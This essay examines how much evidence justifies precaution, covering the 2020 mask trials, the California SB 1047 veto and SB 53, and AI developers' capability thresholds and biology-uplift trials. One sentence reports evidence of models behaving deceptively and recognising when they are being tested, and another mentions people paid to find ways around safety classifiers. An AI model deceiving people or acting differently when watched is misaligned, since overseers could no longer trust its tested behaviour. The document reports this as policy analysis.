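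## The 2020 dispute over face masks and randomized trials

By April 2020 scientists agreed that the coronavirus spread between people, but they disagreed about whether the public should wear face masks. In terms of the threshold rule, the danger was certain and the dispute was about *e*, the share of the harm that a measure would prevent. Critics of public masking wanted evidence from *randomized controlled trials*, which assign people by chance to receive a measure or not and compare the results. Nobody had yet completed such a trial of masks against Covid-19.

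### Why medicine trusts randomized trials

People who choose to wear masks differ from people who don't. Trisha Greenhalgh's *Face coverings for the public* (2020) cites two Hong Kong surveys in which people who wore masks in public also reported more hand-washing and distancing. If such people catch fewer infections, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to their masks. When researchers assign masks at random to enough people, both groups should have similar proportions of careful and careless people, and should also be similar in ways nobody thought to measure.

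Trials can also show that a plausible treatment fails. In *Mask mandates in light of DANMASK-19*, Matthews (2021) recalls public pressure to use hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, against Covid-19. Leading US scientists recommended waiting for trials, which then found harm and no benefit.

Masks are harder to test than drugs, partly because a mask may protect people other than its wearer. Doctors call this *source control*, since the mask blocks the virus as it leaves an infected person. Researchers who give masks to scattered individuals and count infections only among them will miss this effect. To detect it, they have to assign whole villages or towns to get masks or go without.

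Many trial participants also ignore the instructions. Suppose masks cut a wearer's risk by 30%, and 40% of the mask group wear them, against 10% of the comparison group. The mask group will then have only about 9% fewer infections than the comparison group. A government needs that figure to judge whether promoting masks works, but the figure greatly understates how much a mask protects its wearer.

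Small effects can matter in an epidemic because they compound. If each infected person infects 1.2 others, infections grow about sixfold over ten rounds of transmission. If masks cut that rate by 10%, to 1.08, infections only about double. But researchers need a very large trial to distinguish a 10% reduction from chance.

### The case for acting without a trial, and its critics

In *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis*, published on 9 April 2020, Greenhalgh, Schmid and colleagues urged governments to apply the precautionary principle and encourage masks, because the public had "little to lose and potentially something to gain". They admitted the direct evidence was thin. A pooled analysis of ten influenza trials had found 22% fewer infections with masks, but the result was compatible with anything from 49% fewer to 20% more.

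Greenhalgh and colleagues relied more on indirect evidence. Infected people could pass on the virus up to two and a half days before they had symptoms, so if only people with symptoms wore masks, many of those spreading the virus would not be wearing one. Surgical masks also seemed to block the virus in laboratory experiments. Some people feared that public demand would leave hospitals short of masks. Greenhalgh and colleagues answered that manufacturers should make more and that the public could wear cloth masks in the meantime, although they knew of no trial of cloth masks among the public.

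They also compared masks to parachutes, which people use without waiting for a trial. The comparison is poor because a parachute's effect is large enough to be obvious without one. Greenhalgh and colleagues were arguing that even limited protection from masks would be worthwhile, and limited effects are the hardest to detect without a trial.

Graham Martin, Hanna and Dingwall responded by urging caution, and Greenhalgh answered them in May. By her account, they implied that she had misused the precautionary principle, which is normally used to argue for caution about introducing something new whose harms are uncertain. She replied that the principle has no fixed meaning and can equally be used to support a measure that may reduce a harm already happening. Both uses seem reasonable, so the principle can't settle the dispute.

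Martin and colleagues also called the evidence for masks very weak. Greenhalgh answered that almost all the trials had tested whether masks protect the wearer, so they were irrelevant to whether masks stop wearers from infecting others. She was right about the trials, but some of her own evidence was weak too. She noted that transmission had fallen in every country that introduced masks as national policy. Governments tend to introduce such measures when infections are high, and often several at once, so infections might have fallen without masks.

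She also cited a model in which the epidemic would shrink if 60% of people wore masks that were 60% effective. If each infected person would otherwise infect 2.4 others, and masks only reduce spread from infected wearers, that number falls to 2.4 × 0.64, or about 1.5. It falls just below 1, the threshold for the epidemic to shrink, only if masks also protect wearers equally well. The trials she had set aside were relevant to whether they do.

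The critics listed possible harms, including headaches, skin problems, greater public fear, and wearers taking less care in other ways. Greenhalgh replied that nobody had shown home-made coverings to cause physical harm to the public, and that the claim about carelessness was speculative. Her reply was fair, but she did not accept the parallel argument that nobody had shown a benefit in a trial.

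Tom Jefferson, an epidemiologist, and Carl Heneghan, director of Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, had also found too little evidence to support public masking. In *Face coverings for the lay public*, Greenhalgh (2020) wrote that she and they agreed on what the evidence was but interpreted it differently. In *Masking lack of evidence with politics*, published in July, Jefferson and Heneghan (2020) counted twelve earlier trials with about 13,000 participants, which together showed that masks had no significant effect on flu or flu-like illness. They acknowledged that none of the trials had taken place during a pandemic and that the results might not apply to the coronavirus. They mainly complained that so few researchers were running new trials. Of the nine they found on a register, only those in Denmark and Guinea-Bissau would test whether masks protected the public from infection.

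### How the official advice changed

The CDC, by then called the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, at first advised the public against wearing masks. On 4 April 2020 it advised everyone to wear a cloth face covering in public, mainly to protect others. On 14 July it called on all Americans to wear masks.

WHO moved more slowly. In early April it still recommended masks only for health workers and people with symptoms, although it had accepted elsewhere that public masking had a place in severe pandemics. According to *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022), WHO declined to recommend masks for the public until June, citing the lack of community trials and the risk of a false sense of security. Its new guidance is dated 5 June. By then WHO had more evidence of other kinds, but still no trial of public masking against Covid-19 had reported results.

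### What the Danish trial excluded

Denmark did not recommend masks for the public in spring 2020, so researchers there could still compare people who wore them with people who did not. Their trial, DANMASK-19, assigned its first participants on 12 April, three days after Greenhalgh and colleagues published their argument. Bundgaard, Bundgaard and colleagues (2020) reported the results in November in *Effectiveness of Adding a Mask Recommendation to Other Public Health Measures*.

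The trial enrolled 6,024 adults who spent at least three hours a day among other people outside their homes. The researchers advised half of them to wear masks when out and sent them 50 surgical masks each. Of the 4,862 who completed the study, 42 in the mask group (1.8%) and 53 in the comparison group (2.1%) caught the virus within a month. The *odds ratio* was 0.82, which, when infections are this rare, means roughly 18% fewer infections in the mask group.

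The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.54 to 1.23, or from a 46% reduction in infections to a 23% increase. The trial therefore excluded a halving of the wearer's risk, but not a smaller but still useful reduction. The data did not support all values in the interval equally. Brophy (2020), in *Covid-19: controversial trial may actually show that masks protect the wearer*, calculated that they supported a 33% reduction as much as no effect.

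Bundgaard and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in infections from 2% to 1%, which they calculated would require 4,636 people. By the same standard formula, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.6% would take about 35,000. If masks cut infections by 20%, a trial the size of DANMASK-19 had less than a one in five chance of showing a statistically significant benefit.

This is why failing to show that masks work is different from showing that they don't. Finding nothing is weak evidence if the search would probably have missed a real effect, as with the missing proof of spread in January 2020. Someone who thought a 20% reduction and no effect equally likely should lower their confidence in the reduction only from 50% to about 46%. Someone who thought a 50% reduction and no effect equally likely should lower their confidence in the reduction to about 17%.

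Supporters of masks blamed poor compliance for the small difference, and only 46% of the mask group reported wearing masks fully as recommended. But participants who said they had worn masks exactly as instructed had an infection rate of 2.0%, compared with 2.1% in the comparison group. These participants were no longer a randomly assigned group, so that comparison is weak evidence too. False positives may also have hidden part of a real effect. Based on the researchers' estimate of the antibody test's accuracy, about a dozen of the infections in each group could have been false positives.

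Bundgaard and colleagues warned readers not to conclude that masks for everyone would fail, because fewer than 5% of Danes wore them outside hospitals and the trial did not test whether masks stop infected wearers from spreading the virus. Jefferson and Heneghan nevertheless summarized the result in *The Spectator* as "no significant effect for facemask wearers". This was statistically accurate but easy to mistake for proof that masks fail. Brophy's title overstates the case for masks, since he himself calculated about a one in five chance that the mask recommendation did not reduce infections.

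### Trials in Bangladesh, Guinea-Bissau and Norway

Greenhalgh had argued that experiments on mass public health measures are usually impractical. Abaluck and colleagues ran one in 600 villages in rural Bangladesh, with 342,183 adults. They paired the villages and, in one of each pair, gave out free masks and had people promote them in mosques and markets. Mask-wearing was 42% in those villages and 13% in the others. The share of people who had both symptoms and antibodies to the virus was 0.68% with the campaign and 0.76% without it.

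After statistical adjustment, the reduction was about 9%, with an interval from an 18% reduction to no effect. The estimated reduction was 11% for surgical masks and 6% for cloth masks, but the interval for cloth masks ran from a 22% reduction to a 10% increase. If masks caused the whole 9% decline and helped only their wearers, they cut a wearer's risk by roughly 31%.

Distancing may have caused part of the decline. In the villages with the campaign, 29% of people kept their distance from others, compared with 24% in the other villages. This was good evidence against the fear that masks would make people careless, but it made the effect of the masks harder to separate from the effect of distancing.

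Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2021), in *A note on sampling biases in the Bangladesh mask trial*, found a more serious problem. Staff who knew which villages would get masks had reached a larger share of the households there, and those villages had 9% more participants. The number of people with symptoms and antibodies was almost the same in both sets of villages, 1,086 with the campaign and 1,106 without, so the rates differed mainly because of the extra participants. Comparing rates is correct if those participants were as likely to fall ill as everyone else. But if they were healthier or less inclined to report symptoms, the rate in the campaign villages would look lower even if masks did nothing. Chikina and colleagues also tested the villages in pairs and found no significant effect on infections.

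*Effect of distributing locally produced cloth facemasks on COVID-19-like illness*, a 2024 paper on a trial in Guinea-Bissau, reports that 92% of participants said they wore a mask whenever they left home, but observers saw only 40% of people wearing one. Mask wearing differed by just 3 percentage points between the areas that received cloth masks and the others. Even if masks halved a wearer's risk, a gap that small would reduce infections by only about 2%.

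Norwegian researchers ran another trial in early 2023, reported in Solberg, Fretheim and colleagues (2024), *Personal protective effect of wearing surgical face masks in public spaces*. They asked half of 4,647 adults to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks. About 9% of the mask group reported symptoms of a respiratory infection, compared with 12% of the others, a difference of 3.2 percentage points (confidence interval 1.3 to 5.2). The institute that ran the trial announced in *Face masks reduced the risk of respiratory infection* that the results clearly confirmed a protective effect.

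This was too confident. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, a 2025 paper, suggests that people who felt protected by a mask may have been less likely to attribute a cough to an infection. The benefit was largest among participants who already believed masks worked. The trial also lost 21% of the mask group and 14% of the comparison group, a gap twice as large as the difference in symptoms. It found no significant effect on Covid-19 itself, though there were few cases.

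### Where the evidence stands

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published its latest review of masks in January 2023, with Jefferson as first author. The review, *Do physical measures such as hand-washing or wearing masks stop or slow*, pooled six community trials and found a risk ratio of 1.01 for laboratory-confirmed flu or Covid-19, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.42. For flu-like or Covid-like illness, the risk ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.09. According to the abstract, masks "probably" make little or no difference to confirmed infections. This is hard to justify from an interval that includes both a 28% reduction and a 42% increase, and the review itself concludes that the effects are uncertain.

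Many commentators took the review as proof that masks don't work. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called this inaccurate and misleading in *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (March 2023). She said the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses, that its results were inconclusive, and that it could not show whether wearing a mask reduces a person's risk. Cochrane asked Jefferson and his colleagues to reword the summary and abstract, but dropped the request in June 2024.

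More recent work has not settled the dispute. *Understanding and addressing the obstacles to a trial of face masks*, a 2026 study of how to run a mask trial in schools, still describes the evidence as contested and cites trials in which only 25% to 47% of people complied. *Mechanisms Matter*, published in November 2026, uses masks as a case study in combining trial results with evidence about how a measure works. That approach seems sensible for masks, because the laboratory evidence that they filter particles is much stronger than the evidence about what happens when a government tells people to wear them.

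Taken together, the trials suggest that promoting surgical masks may slightly reduce respiratory infections, but they are also consistent with no effect. They give little support to the larger benefits that other studies reported. Bundgaard and colleagues cite a 2020 review that put the reduction in the community at 44%. That review covered observational studies, in which people chose for themselves whether to wear masks.

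### Whether the demand for trials was right

That gap strongly supports Jefferson and Heneghan's position. *Evaluating Masks Through the Lens of Evidence-based Medicine* (2024), a sceptical essay, compared ten reviews and found that those with a smaller share of randomized trials tended to report larger benefits from masks. Without trials, governments could easily have believed that masks were several times more effective than they were, and relaxed other precautions. They would also have known less about whether to hand out surgical or cloth masks.

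But under the threshold rule, a measure as easy as wearing a mask needs less evidence than a burdensome one, and anyone who finds a mask harmful can take it off. Hydroxychloroquine, by contrast, could injure a patient before doctors knew it was useless. Requiring masks by law imposes more on people than recommending them, so it needs better evidence.

Even a recommendation can impose a large total burden, because it applies to so many people. Jefferson and Heneghan cite an estimate from Norway's public health institute that, when infections were rare, 200,000 people would have to wear masks to prevent one infection a week. If a week of mask-wearing costs each person $1 in money and inconvenience, preventing that infection costs $200,000. If infections are a hundred times as common, it costs $2,000. The claim that there was little to lose was therefore much stronger during a severe outbreak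 than in a country with few cases.

Waiting for the Danish results would have delayed advice by seven months, and the results were inconclusive anyway. Greenhalgh was probably right that governments with severe outbreaks should recommend masks in April. Jefferson and Heneghan were right that researchers should have been running many more trials at the same time.

But acting early can make those trials less likely. Henning Bundgaard told Healio (2020) that more randomized studies would be hard to do because masks were by then mandatory in most places. *COVID-19 false dichotomies and a comprehensive review of the evidence* adds that researchers who already believe masks work may hesitate, on ethical grounds, to assign people to go without them. Brophy suggested that further research might not be worth its cost, as the evidence was already good enough for a cheap measure.

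Researchers can still run trials after officials advise people to wear masks. Bangladesh had made masks mandatory, but months later most people in the comparison villages went without them, so researchers could test a campaign to increase mask use without asking anyone to stop. In April 2020, when there were too few masks for everyone, governments could have run a similar trial by choosing at random which towns received the first supplies. They could have started protecting people while measuring the effect.

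## State AI laws in the United States: from the California veto to published safety frameworks

Opponents of SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, questioned both the danger and the proposed measure, whereas in the dispute over masks everyone accepted the danger. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law from the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

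Politicians may have been willing to require disclosure on thin evidence but wanted more proof before imposing more demanding duties. Alternatively, the evidence or the lobbying may have changed during that year.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mainly covered AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon made with a model's help, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill excluded harm from information that people could reasonably find elsewhere.

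Many of the bill's requirements would have produced information. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, test each model before release and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would have given legal protection to employees who reported dangers.

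The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut down every copy they controlled. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. Developers would not have needed a licence. They would have judged for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could have sued them if they judged wrongly.

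### The evidence on each side

The bill's supporters had no record of harm to cite. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) said the bill targeted models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist", trained with about ten times the computation of any model of the time. It thought GPT-4, then among the most capable models, was unlikely to be able to cause a critical harm, and it accepted that models above the bill's threshold might also prove harmless. The committee based its case for acting largely on warnings from AI researchers, company heads and former employees. It also quoted a think tank's view that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late.

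Four professors, two of them winners of computing's Turing Award, made a similar argument in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). They accepted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but judged them probable and serious enough to justify testing and basic precautions. They predicted that dropping these measures would look even more clearly mistaken within a year, once the next generation of models was out.

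Trade associations and think tanks replied that the harms were "entirely theoretical". In their joint letter, NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups pointed out that nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. They also cited research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. That finding has little bearing on one of the bill's main concerns, that a person could use a model to build a weapon.

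Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made the best-known statement of the objection. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. A week later, she and seven other California Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this a rare move into state politics.

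Lofgren was right about the record, but the record covered existing models and the bill was about much larger ones. If a model the size of GPT-4 would have been harmless whether or not its successors were dangerous, its good record is almost no evidence of whether its successors are safe.

Her other argument was stronger. She noted that developers had no standardized tests for determining with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm. This is an objection to the measure that doesn't dispute the danger. With unreliable tests, a developer could release a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one, so a ban on risky releases might prevent little harm. This is less of a problem for a requirement to publish test results, because outsiders can then criticise the tests.

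Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) seem to have applied different standards of evidence to different parts of the bill. In a letter to the Speaker of the state Assembly on 19 August, they said the bill's core functions had no sound evidentiary basis, but they supported its protections for whistleblowers and welcomed its public reporting requirements.

### Disagreement about the costs

The opponents also expected the bill to do a lot of damage. Lofgren feared that developers would stop releasing *open-source* models, which anyone can download and modify, if they could be liable for what other people did with them. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to the liability, to the identity checks that cloud companies would have to make on large customers, and to "kill switches". The objection to kill switches was overstated by then, since developers would not have had to shut down copies outside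 their control. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI wanted to leave regulation to the federal government and claimed that companies would leave California.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called it absurd to expect large companies to withdraw from California, the world's fifth-largest economy. The bill would have applied to any developer doing business there, wherever it was based. But Lofgren could point to Meta, which had just decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. Withholding a product is a much smaller step than leaving a market, but people there still lose access to the product.

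How much evidence the bill needed depends heavily on who was right about its costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing and auditing a model costs $5 million and would prevent a quarter of the damage from a $50 billion catastrophe. By the threshold rule, this is worth doing if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.04%. If the law also drives away $1 billion of business, the threshold rises to about 8%. Two people could therefore agree on the danger and still disagree about whether there was enough evidence for the bill.

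### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

He objected first that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether people were using it in high-risk settings.

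The first complaint was partly fair. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost threshold, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less. But this is a reason to cover more models, which would have burdened more companies.

Newsom then turned to evidence, refusing to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. A trajectory analysis studies where those capabilities are heading, so he was asking for a better forecast rather than proof that people had already been harmed. He came closer to Lofgren's standard elsewhere in the message, where he praised federal work on "demonstrable risks" and mentioned more than a dozen bills he had just signed against "specific, known risks". He did not say what finding would have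 been enough.

The objection about evidence was therefore important in the veto message, but it was not the main one. The complaints about targeting would have applied even if someone had proved the danger. But they can hardly have been decisive alone, since the law the governor signed a year later also singles out large models, regardless of how people use them. Perhaps he thought crude targeting was acceptable when the duties were light.

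Newsom's veto message was a public justification and may not have given all his reasons. He opened it by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Google thanked him for the veto, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and rejected any suggestion that the bill was not based on evidence.

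### What Newsom's experts concluded

Newsom asked a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two other scholars to study the question. The group published its results on 17 June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) and took no position on any particular bill.

Bommasani and colleagues rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. They said policymakers should also use modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and *adversarial testing*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They argued that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode. That is true, but the prediction rests on well-tested physics, as predictions about asteroid impacts do, whereas they described methods for testing AI models as immature.

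One of their historical comparisons was the early internet. Researchers had warned about weak computer security for years before 1988, when a student released a program that copied itself beyond his control and infected 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Many of the weaknesses remained as the network became commercial, because by then its basic design was hard to change. The other main cases were tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies publicly played down dangers they knew about. All three warnings turned out to be right, so these cases, like Copple's military examples, leave out false alarms.

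Bommasani and colleagues also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and one of them had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Google had found that a model reached the company's early-warning level for help with serious cyberattacks. There was also more evidence of models behaving deceptively and recognising when someone was testing them.

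The professors' prediction that the case would look stronger within a year had held up fairly well for evidence of dangerous abilities, but not for evidence of actual harm. The new evidence was still ambiguous, since a model that outscores virologists on written questions may or may not enable a novice to grow a virus in a laboratory. Much of it also came from the developers' own reports, which California did not yet require them to publish.

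The experts mainly recommended public disclosure, access for outside evaluators, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents, which would produce more such evidence.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy addresses Newsom's complaint about size by listing four kinds of threshold a law could use: the size of the company, the cost of training, the model's performance in tests, and its impact, such as the number of users. It calls all thresholds imperfect and advises lawmakers to pick one that suits the purpose of the rule and replace it when it stops working. A threshold based on tested abilities would follow the danger more closely than one based on cost, but a model would have to be tested before anyone knew whether the law covered it, whereas a developer can estimate the cost before training begins.

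### What SB 53 kept and dropped

A California State Senate press release promoting SB 53 quoted the experts' finding that the evidence had grown. SB 53, in force since January 2026, keeps many of SB 1047's disclosure requirements but drops its ban on risky releases.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
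| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Releasing a model | Forbidden at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No such duty |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
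| Largest fine | 10% of training computation cost, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose information, but it can also indirectly limit what they do. If a company's published framework rules out releasing a model with certain abilities, releasing one breaks the law. However, the company sets that limit itself and may change it as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change.

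### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed that ban and brought the act close to SB 53.

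Illinois's SB 315, a similar law signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit lets someone outside the company check its claims, but does not stop it from releasing a model. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended outside checks partly because tobacco companies misled the public about their products for decades.

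### Whether it was the duties, the evidence or the lobbying

California's Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, and New York's legislature also passed a ban on risky releases. In both states, the governor kept the ban from becoming law, so it is wrong to say that legislators rejected costly duties for lack of proof.

The idea fits some of the opponents much better. Lofgren and Eshoo accepted disclosure but rejected the heavier duties in the same letter, on the same evidence. Newsom's two decisions also accepted disclosure and rejected heavier duties, though the evidence had changed between them.

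The stronger evidence of danger probably helped SB 53 pass by making the danger harder to dismiss. But it does not explain why SB 53 is weaker than the bill Newsom had vetoed and lacks that bill's ban on risky releases, since stronger evidence should have made a strict law easier to justify.

Lobbying is harder to rule out. The AI company Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but opposition remained. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* reports that OpenAI told Newsom companies should have to comply only with federal standards, and that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz suggested some California bills might be unconstitutional. Resistance may have softened mainly because SB 53 required less, since many AI companies already published safety frameworks. Companies also tend to fight hardest against the duties that need the most evidence, so doubts about the evidence and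 pressure from industry would usually lead to the same law.

Audits are a partial exception. They are a form of *process regulation*, meaning rules that require disclosure, testing or record-keeping without limiting what anyone may build or sell. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that poor scientific understanding of AI can be a reason to postpone limits on it, but is a reason to adopt process regulation. SB 53 left out SB 1047's audits, which suggests that the burden on companies mattered as well as the lack of proof. However, Lofgren's point about immature testing is a more defensible reason for delay, because auditors need agreed standards to check against. Illinois has left until 2028 for those standards to develop.

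## AI companies that acted because a danger could not be ruled out

SB 53 requires large AI developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each put stronger safeguards on a new model without having shown that it was dangerous enough to need them. Lofgren had opposed SB 1047 partly because the evidence of such danger was thin, and that evidence was still inconclusive when the two companies acted.

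### How a capability threshold works

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI model's developer has promised stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic's threshold for weapons was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology was the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

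No company can directly test whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, because that would mean asking a novice to make one. Testers instead give the model written questions about laboratory problems, give it harmless tasks that call for similar skills, or ask experts to try to get dangerous help from it. Because a model that scores well may still be little help in a laboratory, the company often can't tell whether the model is capable enough to be dangerous.

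When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, a company's response depends on the burden of proof. The company could add safeguards only after showing that the model has crossed, or it could add them unless it can rule this out. If testers see a 30% chance that the model has crossed, a company that acts only above 90% would do nothing, while one that holds off only below 5% would add the safeguards. Anthropic took the second approach, explaining that its stronger protections also applied to any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Because "sufficiently far" is not a number, the company kept a good deal of discretion.

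Tests can never rule out a danger completely, so a strict rule of acting whenever a danger can't be ruled out would eventually apply to every capable model. That is tolerable if the safeguards impose little burden, but the rule would be a poor way to decide whether to withdraw a useful model altogether.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed the stronger protections, but could not rule it out. Opus 4 had done clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

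Anthropic released a second model at the same time, Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, and kept it under the ordinary protections. This suggests that the test results had some influence, but they were not the only reason. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted them ready before they were needed and expected to improve them through use.

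The main protection was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid people to find ways around the classifiers. Because a model's files are very large, it limited how fast data could leave its systems to make the model harder to steal.

The classifiers needed extra computing power, which Anthropic called moderate, and they sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Vetted users could get exemptions. Anthropic still launched Opus 4, and could remove the protections if it later found that the model was below the threshold. Like Taiwan's checks on flights from Wuhan, these measures were fairly light and easy to stop, so Anthropic did not need strong evidence to justify them.

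### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated the model as High capability in biology, though it acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier OpenAI models on questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, although all of them beat the average human score of 40%. On a similar test about common laboratory methods, the agent did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged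 1.5.

OpenAI also asked seven specialists to try a version of the model without safeguards. They thought it could considerably help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment, and some of the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI acted because its previous models had already been close to the threshold. Each recent improvement looked minor, but together they could push a model past it. This is a good argument against comparing each model only with its predecessor, since a company that does so may never see a change large enough to worry about.

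The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to do severe harm, but thought releasing it without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the High classification a significant step.

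When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also treated the reasoning version as High capability, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. By then, OpenAI seemed to be making this precaution its regular practice.

### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 tested how much AI helps beginners with biology, and they gave very different impressions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used only computer-based tasks. Novices with AI models got more than 17% of the answers right, against about 5% for novices with only the internet. The other trial took place in a laboratory.

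*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 without its classifiers. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked on harmless tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus. They received safety training and a short course in using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory work.

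Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them grew human cells, compared with 55% of the others, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further on tasks they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

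Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. As the weeks passed, people in the AI group came to see AI as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Like the Danish mask trial, this one could have missed a useful effect. Still, the counts are some evidence against a large effect. Someone who thought a doubling of the odds and no effect were equally likely should lower their confidence in the doubling from 50% to about 30%.

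Sceptics can fairly conclude that good scores on written tests exaggerated the danger from novices. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk now looked lower than most experts had inferred from those scores. He also warned that the trial might underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools. For instance, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine.

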